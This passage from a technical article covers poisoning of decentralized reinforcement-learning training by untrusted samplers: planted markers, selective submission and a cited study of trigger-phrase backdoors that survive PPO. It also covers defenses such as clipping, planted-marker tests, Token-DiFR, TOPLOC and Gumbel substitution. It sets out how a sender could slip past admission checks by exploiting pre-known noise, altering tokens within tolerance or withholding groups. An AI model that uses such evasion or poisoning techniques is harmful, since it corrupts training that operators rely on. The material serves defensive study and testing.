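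Clipping may also keep a run stable while the model learns from outside text. *MOER* (2026), like LUFFY, trains on a mixture of expert text and the model's own answers. When each batch of 64 rollouts was split into four updates of 16, LUFFY, which has no clipping, collapsed midway through training. *MOER*, which clips the ratios of the model's own tokens, remained stable. This agrees with the finding of Yao and colleagues that clipping prevents collapse on stale rollouts. The clipping range needed tuning, because the answers lost their variety with limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Raising the upper limit to 1.24 kept the variety steady.

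Some trainers weaken even the delay for rare tokens. The method in the *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025), for example, preserves part of a token's gradient beyond the upper limit so that the model can keep learning rare, useful actions. This would also let the model keep learning rare planted tokens.

### Choosing among honest samples

No likelihood ratio computed from the log-probabilities of submitted answers can show that the sender discarded other answers. The length attack, for which Blagoev and colleagues drew 80 samples per question, is one example of this problem. If someone draws many answers from the correct model and submits only the longest correct ones, every token is a genuine sample, so the recomputed log-probabilities are ordinary, the reported ones can be truthful, and each token's ratio is close to 1.

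If a habit appears in a share a of the model's answers, the chance of finding it at least once in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

This gives the earlier figure of 55% for a 1% habit after 80 draws. The chance is 11% after 12 draws and 95% after 300.

Selection changes the distribution of whole answers. If a sender keeps drawing until the habit appears and submits only answers with it, each such answer is 100 times as likely to arrive as it would be from an honest sampler. The true ratio for the whole answer is therefore 0.01. The trainer can't calculate this ratio without knowing the selection rule, because multiplying the token probabilities gives only the probability of drawing the answer in a single attempt.

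The surprise test from the previous section can't detect the difference either. An event with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6 nats. Even if all 4.6 nats were added to the total surprise of a 200-token answer, z would rise by only 4.6/√200 = 0.33, which is well within normal variation.

With this method, however, a sender can select only behavior that the model already shows. The penguin sentence would take about 800 trillion draws, so a sender would have to type it. Even common habits can take many draws. If 1% of answers show a habit, 40% are correct, and the two are unrelated, a sender needs 750 draws on average to submit three correct answers that show the habit. The attack needs fewer draws as it succeeds, and if training raises the habit's rate to 10%, the average falls to 75.

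In INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues used a fixed seed to assign problems to samplers. This would have hindered the false-sum attack, because the attacker needed to choose problems involving 2 and 2. Someone could still draw many answers to an assigned problem and send only some of them.

An operator can look for selection by comparing samplers. A habit found in 1% of answers should appear about once in 96 honest answers. If it appears 24 times in one sampler's answers and hardly ever in other samplers' answers to similar problems, chance can't reasonably explain the difference. But the operator has to know what to count. Length is easy to log, but searching 10,000 phrases at a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 10 false alarms even if every sampler were honest.

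### A planted-marker test

The published experiments leave out many trainer settings, so operators have good reason to test their own. They can add a harmless marker to known rollouts in an isolated copy of the system and check whether the model learns it. The code that Blagoev and colleagues released could be a starting point.

1. Copy the production trainer with a smaller model. Keep its loss, updates per batch, ratio denominator, clip limits, penalty, rejection rules and learning rate.
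2. Choose a marker that the reward checker ignores, such as the penguin sentence.
3. Insert it into correct answers that make up a fixed share of all rollouts. A share of 25% allows comparison with the published experiment, and runs at 5% and 1% show how quickly the effect falls.
4. Run a control with the same initial weights, prompts and answers but no marker.
5. Log the marker tokens separately from all others.
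6. At regular intervals, generate new answers to held-out prompts and count those with the marker.

For the marker tokens, the operator should record the advantage, the update ratio in each minibatch, the sampler ratio if the trainer has one, and the fractions that clipping and masking remove. The operator should also record how many marked and unmarked answers each rejection test drops. Averages over all tokens would hide the result, because a five-token marker in a quarter of 200-token answers makes up only about 0.6% of the tokens.

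Counting the marker in new answers is a slow way to detect learning. If none of 1,000 answers contains it, its true frequency could still be as high as about 0.3%. The trainer can detect learning earlier by calculating the marker's log-probability at a few fixed points in held-out solutions. The penguin sentence starts at about −34. If training raises this to −10, the model has learned a great deal but would still write the sentence there only once in 22,000 attempts. Because models may first produce near misses, as they did with "All hail to the thief", the count should include close variants.

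A trainer that uses reported probabilities needs two versions of the test. In one, the marker's tokens come with their true probability of 1. In the other, they come with the trainer's own probabilities, as they would from a sender who misreports the true values.

The operator should also repeat the test with different seeds and, if possible, more than one model size, because results from a small model can mislead. Sanderson and colleagues first trained models to comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, then ran PPO with a reward model trained on partly poisoned preferences. The attack failed entirely on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but the behavior survived in larger models.

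The same experiments are a reason to delete the test weights afterwards instead of trying to train the marker out. PPO with clean preferences reduced the triggered behavior to almost zero, so training seemed to have removed it. But when 5% of the preference pairs were poisoned, the behavior reappeared in the larger models. The same poisoning had almost no effect without the earlier training.

### Interpreting the results

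| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The marker's update ratio is 1 in every minibatch, and the marker spreads | The trainer makes one update per batch, so clipping never acts |
| Clipping removes more marker tokens in later minibatches, but the marker still spreads | Clipping may be slowing the learning, but it does not stop it |
| The marker spreads only when its reported probabilities match the trainer's | The protection comes from the sampler ratio and depends on honest reports |
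| A test rejects most marked answers and few unmarked ones | The test works for text this improbable |
| A test rejects many answers in both runs | The threshold is too strict for honest rollouts |
| The marker never appears in new answers, but its log-probability keeps rising | The model is learning it slowly, and the run was too short |
| Nothing changes, although no filter removed the marker | The marked answers may have had zero advantage, so the test shows nothing |

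To attribute a result to one protection, the operator has to repeat the run with that protection off. For example, if the marker appears in half of new answers after 30 batches without clipping and after 50 with it, clipping delayed the marker by 20 batches at that learning rate. A rising clip fraction alone doesn't show such a delay, because the copies that remain in the loss may be enough to teach the marker.

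The penguin sentence is easy for a likelihood test to catch, so catching it is little evidence that the test would catch plausible content. Another run should use a marker made of ordinary words, such as "Let us check this twice", that passes the rejection tests but seldom appears in the control. To test selection, the operator can pick a harmless habit that already appears in about 5% of the small model's answers, draw extra samples, and submit a disproportionate number that have it. Filling 3 of 12 places in each group takes about 60 draws per prompt, or more if only correct answers count. The token ratios, clip fractions and rejection rates should then look much like the control's. If the habit still becomes more common in new answers, the trainer is learning from the operator's selection even though none of its likelihood measurements detect it.

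## Checking the random draw as well as the probability

A likelihood test shows whether the policy could have written a token. A token with a probability of 0.1 passes whether the sampler drew it by chance, a person typed it, or someone kept it as the best of 80 attempts. An operator can run a stricter test by fixing the random numbers before the sampler starts. The weights and random numbers then determine one correct token at each position, which the trainer can compute and compare with the token the sampler sent.

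### The Gumbel-max trick

Many generation programs, including vLLM, already sample in a way that suits this check. They add a random number to each token's logit and choose the token with the largest total. To get the random number, the program draws U uniformly between 0 and 1, separately for each token, and computes

G = −log(−log U)

Numbers produced this way follow the Gumbel distribution. Using them as the noise means the sampler selects each token with exactly its softmax probability.

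Suppose the policy is choosing among three tokens, and the values of U are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5. (Log-probabilities can replace logits here, because the two differ by the same constant for every token.)

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Noise G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.7 | −0.36 | −0.19 | −0.54 |
| then | 0.2 | −1.61 | 2.25 | 0.64 |
| thus | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.37 | −1.94 |

"Then" wins this draw, although "so" is more likely. Over many draws, "so" would win 70% of the time, "then" 20% and "thus" 10%.

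Now suppose a sender submits "thus" because they prefer it. The token's probability of 0.1 would pass any sensible likelihood test, but its total is 2.58 below the winner's. This difference is the token's gap, which is 0 for the winner. Rounding can't explain a gap this large. If two machines' logits differ by at most 0.05, they can choose different tokens only when the two best totals are within 0.1 of each other.

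A token that the policy drew has a gap at or near 0, no matter how improbable the token was. Checking the gap therefore avoids the main fault of a probability floor, which is that it rejects many long honest answers.

### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues use the gap in their main method, Token-DiFR. The operator gives the sampler a seed, the number from which a program generates all its random numbers. The sampler sends only the finished text. A trusted machine later runs that text through the model, regenerates the noise from the seed, and computes each token's gap.

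With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, honest samplers on various hardware chose the same token as the trusted machine about 99% of the time. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the match rate was usually 97% to 100%, but fell to 95% with Hugging Face's generation software.

Samplers that used the wrong seed still matched on 76% to 85% of tokens, because a model often gives one token such a high probability that the noise doesn't change which token is chosen. The remaining tokens were enough to detect the wrong seed. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the average gap over 100 tokens was larger for a wrong-seed sampler than for an honest one more than 99.9% of the time. Detecting weights reduced to 4 bits this reliably took about 300 tokens. Detecting intermediate results stored in 8 bits, a much smaller change, typically took between 1,000 and 5,000. Tuning the temperature of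 a 4-bit model had let it pass the tests based on average surprise, but Token-DiFR still detected it.

Wrong-seed detection can also catch someone who draws several answers to a prompt and picks which one to send, which likelihood tests can't detect. If the operator assigns the seed, only one of 80 answers can use it. The other 79 come from different random numbers, so the check would flag any of them as having the wrong seed.

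To detect planted text, an operator should check the largest gaps as well as the average. Karvonen and colleagues tested a bug that replaced 1% of draws with a random choice between the two most likely tokens. With the 30-billion-parameter model and mixed hardware, the average gap did not expose the bug. Given 10,000 tokens, a statistic that used only the largest 0.01% of gaps perfectly separated output with the bug from output without it. A planted sentence also produces a few large gaps in otherwise ordinary text.

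### Checking activations instead

INTELLECT-2 used a check that doesn't involve the random draw, described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). Once every 32 tokens, the sampler records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. The operator recomputes the values and allows for small differences between GPUs. In tests, this distinguished the right model from others without error. It also detected hidden instructions, such as a short added prompt to praise tacos in every answer. Jaghouar and colleagues found that it slowed generation by about 1%.

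But a sender can pass the check by running a typed sentence, or text from a smaller model, through the right model. Ong and colleagues say an operator would have to inspect the sampling itself to catch the smaller model.

### Gumbel substitution

Fanucci and El Hassani use shared noise to decide what the model learns, as well as to check samplers. Their method, Gumbel substitution, runs on Reliquary, the open network that they operate. It has five steps:

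1. For each new version of the weights, the network's coordinator draws a secret number and publishes a cryptographic hash of it. The hash commits the coordinator to the secret without revealing it. The coordinator reveals the secret once the version is more than 16 versions old.
2. From the secret, the prompt and the version, the coordinator derives a code that fixes the noise for every position of the 16 answers in a group. The code doesn't depend on who the sampler is, and the noise comes out identical to the last bit on the three kinds of GPU they tested and on a CPU.
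3. The sampler adds the noise to its own logits, takes the largest total at each position, and sends back only the tokens.
4. The trainer runs the answer through the latest weights, adds the same noise, and finds its own pick at each position.
5. The trainer applies the answer's advantage to its own pick instead of the sampler's token. The sampler's tokens stay in place as the context for later positions.

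In symbols, if h is the sampler's text so far, v* the trainer's pick and A the answer's advantage, each position adds

−A log p(v* | h)

to the loss. Suppose the sampler wrote "so" in the earlier example, while the trainer's pick is "then". If the answer was correct, the trainer raises the probability of "then" at that position and reads the rest of the answer as a continuation of "so".

The same comparison determines which answers enter the loss. A position is uncertain if its most likely token has a probability below 0.99, and the match rate is the share of uncertain positions at which the two picks agree. An answer is admitted if its match rate is at least 0.90, no gap exceeds 8, and the gap of its final end-of-sequence token is at most 1. Samplers earn money only for matching tokens in admitted answers.

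The limit of 8 handles very unlikely planted text well. For a token typed without regard to the noise, the chance that the gap exceeds g is

1 / (1 + e^g × p/(1 − p))

where p is the trainer's probability for the token. For "Penguins", with p = 0.000002 and g = 8, this is 99.4%. For the wrong digit in 2 + 2 = 5, it would be 77% if the policy gave the digit a probability of 0.0001, but only 3% at 0.01. When the wrong digit does get through, the trainer's own pick at that position is still usually 4, so the loss reinforces the correct sum.

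### Why the drift averages out

Drift, the part of the update that imitates the sampler, is zero for tokens drawn from the trainer's own distribution. If the noise at a position is independent of the text before it, the token the trainer picks is exactly such a draw, so the expected update is zero for any fixed advantage. This holds regardless of the sampler's hardware, its precision or how old its weights are. Unlike score centering, the method doesn't need probabilities from the sampler.

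If a person types text without looking at the noise, the answer's advantage doesn't depend on the noise either. By this result, the expected update should then be zero at every typed position, except for a small effect from the admission tests, which do depend on the noise. Fanucci and El Hassani did not test this with planted content. Their experiments cover numerical mismatch and outdated weights.

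Their production system has a little drift because it picks tokens using a final layer computed in 32-bit precision but computes the gradient through one computed in 16-bit. On 8.6 million tokens, the two distributions differed by about 0.5% of the probability at each position.

The update also differs from the one that fully on-policy training would produce, because the text before each position and the reward both come from the sampler's rollout. When the policy's pick differs from the sampler's, "then" gets credit for an answer that continued from "so". This biases the update if one of the two tokens leads to better answers.

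To see whether such positions matter more than others, Fanucci and El Hassani generated 8 to 16 continuations from each of the two tokens at 1,000 disagreements in mathematics problems. The average difference in reward between the two tokens was 0.096, compared with 0.103 at 1,000 similar positions without a disagreement. Disagreements therefore don't seem to cluster at the decisive steps of a solution, at least in mathematics.

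### What the match rate measures

The match rate also shows how far the sampler's distribution is from the trainer's. The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If both sides use the same Gumbel noise, the chance D that their picks differ satisfies

TV ≤ D ≤ 2TV / (1 + TV)

In the earlier two-token example, where the trainer's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the sampler's are both 0.5, TV is 0.4 and D must lie between 0.4 and 0.57. With only two tokens, D is exactly 0.4. An operator can also use these limits to bound the average TV from the match rate. A match rate of 0.979 gives D = 0.021, so the average TV is between about 0.011 and 0.021, assuming the sampler followed the noise.

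The number of disagreements depends considerably on the sampling method. Some programs draw one random number per position, add up the probabilities in order of token ID, and stop at the token where the total passes that number. Tiny differences in the probabilities of many unlikely tokens then add up and shift the boundaries of the likely ones. In the laboratory, this method produced 2.1 to 2.6 times as many disagreements as sampling with Gumbel noise. An early admission test based on this method rejected 55 of 64 honest groups on instruction-following tasks.

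With Gumbel noise, honest samplers on five types of graphics card had match rates within 0.0006 of one another, but numerical precision affected match rates much more.

| Sampler | Match rate at uncertain positions |
|---|---|
| 32-bit final layer | 0.994 |
| 16-bit final layer | 0.986 |
| 8-bit stored intermediate results | 0.985 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.963 to 0.970 |
| 4-bit weights | about 0.855 |

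By excluding 4-bit weights, the minimum of 0.90 also removes a financial incentive to use them. Without a minimum, someone with an RTX 3090 could earn 59% more by switching to 4-bit weights, because faster generation would more than make up for the unpaid tokens.

### Laboratory runs

Fanucci and El Hassani first measured drift without training, using the older sampling method. They gave every token the same advantage and computed the expected gradient. With an honest 16-bit sampler, drift was at least 170 times as large without correction as with substitution, and 4,800 times as large when they added strong noise to the sampler's weights.

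They also tried the simpler remedy of training only on tokens where the two picks agreed, but this increased the measured drift for an honest sampler to about 3.5 times its uncorrected size. The drift probably grew because numerical differences change the pick more often for rare tokens than for common ones. Dropping disagreements then removes a disproportionate share of rare tokens, which pushes the model toward its most likely choices at every position.

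The training runs used a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on grade-school mathematics. Under strong mismatch, the sampler's weights were noisy and four steps old. A more realistic sampler had 8-bit weights with the same delay. The comparison runs used a correction that combines masking with score centering and had access to the sampler's true probabilities. The table shows the average reward over the last 20 steps, with two values where two seeds were used.

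| Mismatch and length | Learning rate | Uncorrected | Substitution | Correction with true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 120 steps | 0.000005 | Collapsed at steps 41 and 44 | 0.824, 0.805 | 0.844, 0.824 |
| Strong, 120 steps | 0.000002 | 0.791 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| Strong, long run | 0.000002 | Collapsed at step 184 | 0.779 after 323 steps | Not reported |
| 8-bit weights, 120 steps | 0.000002 | 0.816 | 0.765 | Stopped early |

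Substitution does not need honest reports, yet it did nearly as well as a correction that does. At the lower learning rate, uncorrected training looked better than both in the first 120 steps, although its answers were already becoming less varied. A short comparison can therefore favor a run that is about to fail.

With the 8-bit sampler, substitution lowered reward by about 0.05, and uncorrected training did not collapse. An operator who uses similar samplers, low learning rates and short runs might gain no stability from the method. All these results come from one small model with one or two seeds.

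### The open-network run

Fanucci and El Hassani trained a 9-billion-parameter model on Reliquary from October 22 to November 2, 2026. The tasks included mathematics, programming, following instructions and using software tools. The trainer used 15.75 billion tokens from 161 sampler accounts over 158 optimizer steps. The average match rate was 0.979, and the trainer substituted its own pick for 1.21% of the tokens. It never skipped a step because of an abnormal gradient.

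Individual samplers' match rates on mathematics clustered tightly near the values in the laboratory table, although few samplers had declared their hardware. Early in the run, one sampler's answers had match rates as low as 0.58, and the admission tests rejected eight of its groups. Fanucci and El Hassani could not tell whether the sampler was faulty or cheating.

The model improved on all eight benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, its score rose from 17.3% to 43.6%. This shows that a model can learn from strangers' samplers under these rules, but not that substitution was necessary, because there was no comparison run without it. Fanucci and El Hassani themselves point out that the learning rate was 0.000002, at which even the strongly mismatched laboratory run lasted until step 184. They also ran the evaluations on their own network, and no outside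 group has yet repeated the run.

The match rate fell from 0.990 in the first 20 steps to between 0.97 and 0.98 later, mainly on tool use and instruction following. Older weights accounted for little of the decline, and the rest remains unexplained.

### What a sender can still do

A sender could alter more than 150 tokens in a 4,000-token answer and still pass the admission tests, provided that no gap exceeded 8. About half the positions in the production data were uncertain, so such an answer would have about 2,000 of them. The minimum match rate allows 200 disagreements at those positions, while an honest sampler with a match rate of 0.979 would produce only about 42. The trainer would not train the policy directly on the altered tokens, but they would change the context for every later token.

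A more capable sender could exploit the noise. The code for a group fixes the noise for whole answers, so the sender knows the noise at position 500 before writing position 1. A token with a probability of 1 in 4,000 is drawn about once in 4,000 positions. The sender can calculate where the noise favors that token and steer the earlier text so that the token makes sense there. The trainer then picks the token the sender wanted, so it counts as a match. This breaks the assumption that the noise is independent of the preceding text, so the proof of zero drift no longer applies. Revealing each position's noise only after the sampler has committed to the earlier text would prevent this, but the sampler would have to wait for the coordinator at every token.

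Senders can also withhold a whole group after looking at its 16 answers, though they can't redraw any of them. Suppose a habit appears in 1% of the model's answers. About 15% of groups contain it at least once. A sender who submits only those groups raises the habit's share of submitted answers to 6.7%, but gives up payment for the other 85% of groups. This is much weaker than free selection, where every submitted answer could have the habit.

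Some checks also come too late to protect the model. When a gap exceeds 3, the coordinator grades the answer again using the trainer's picks, but only after the optimizer step. In the production run, 70 groups lost their payment this way after the model had trained on them.

Like the likelihood tests, the method requires sampler and trainer to use the same model. Samplers must also run one fixed version of vLLM and can't use speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a large model by having a small one propose tokens. Small software faults can make honest answers look like cheating. In the first version, vLLM reset a position counter whenever it paused an answer to free memory, so the sampler then used noise from the wrong positions. This affected 47.5% of honest answers on RTX 3090 cards and 21.5% on A6000 cards, which have more memory.

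### Exact reproducibility

All these tolerances exist because two machines can compute slightly different logits from the same weights. Developers can make the log-probabilities identical to the last bit by having the generator and the trainer perform every rounding step in the same order.

Making training and inference agree exactly used to be very slow. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, an exact run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 2.4 times as long as an ordinary one. Jiang's *IsoExec* reports a much smaller slowdown for a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on a server with eight H100 chips, where the average training step took 25% longer (1,534 seconds instead of 1,225). In October 2026, vLLM announced exact agreement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 91% of normal generation speed.

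Exactness does not necessarily improve the model. Jiang saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps. The deterministic mode in verl usually reduces throughput by 10% to 30%, according to the documentation page *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, which recommends the mode only for debugging, testing and research.

The greater drawback for an open network is the restriction on hardware. Both sides need matching low-level code that developers have tested for each type of chip. IsoExec does not yet support NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, so requiring it would exclude the RTX PRO 6000 cards that some Reliquary samplers declared. A network of volunteers' Macs and gaming cards would lose many of its members.

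Exact log-probabilities also can't show whether the policy sampled a token or someone typed it, because both machines compute the same log-probability for typed text. An operator would still need to fix the sampling noise in advance and score each answer with the same version of the weights that generated it. Then the trainer could reject an answer over a single mismatched token. Senders could no longer alter text within a tolerance or choose favorable noise, and could influence training only by withholding groups.
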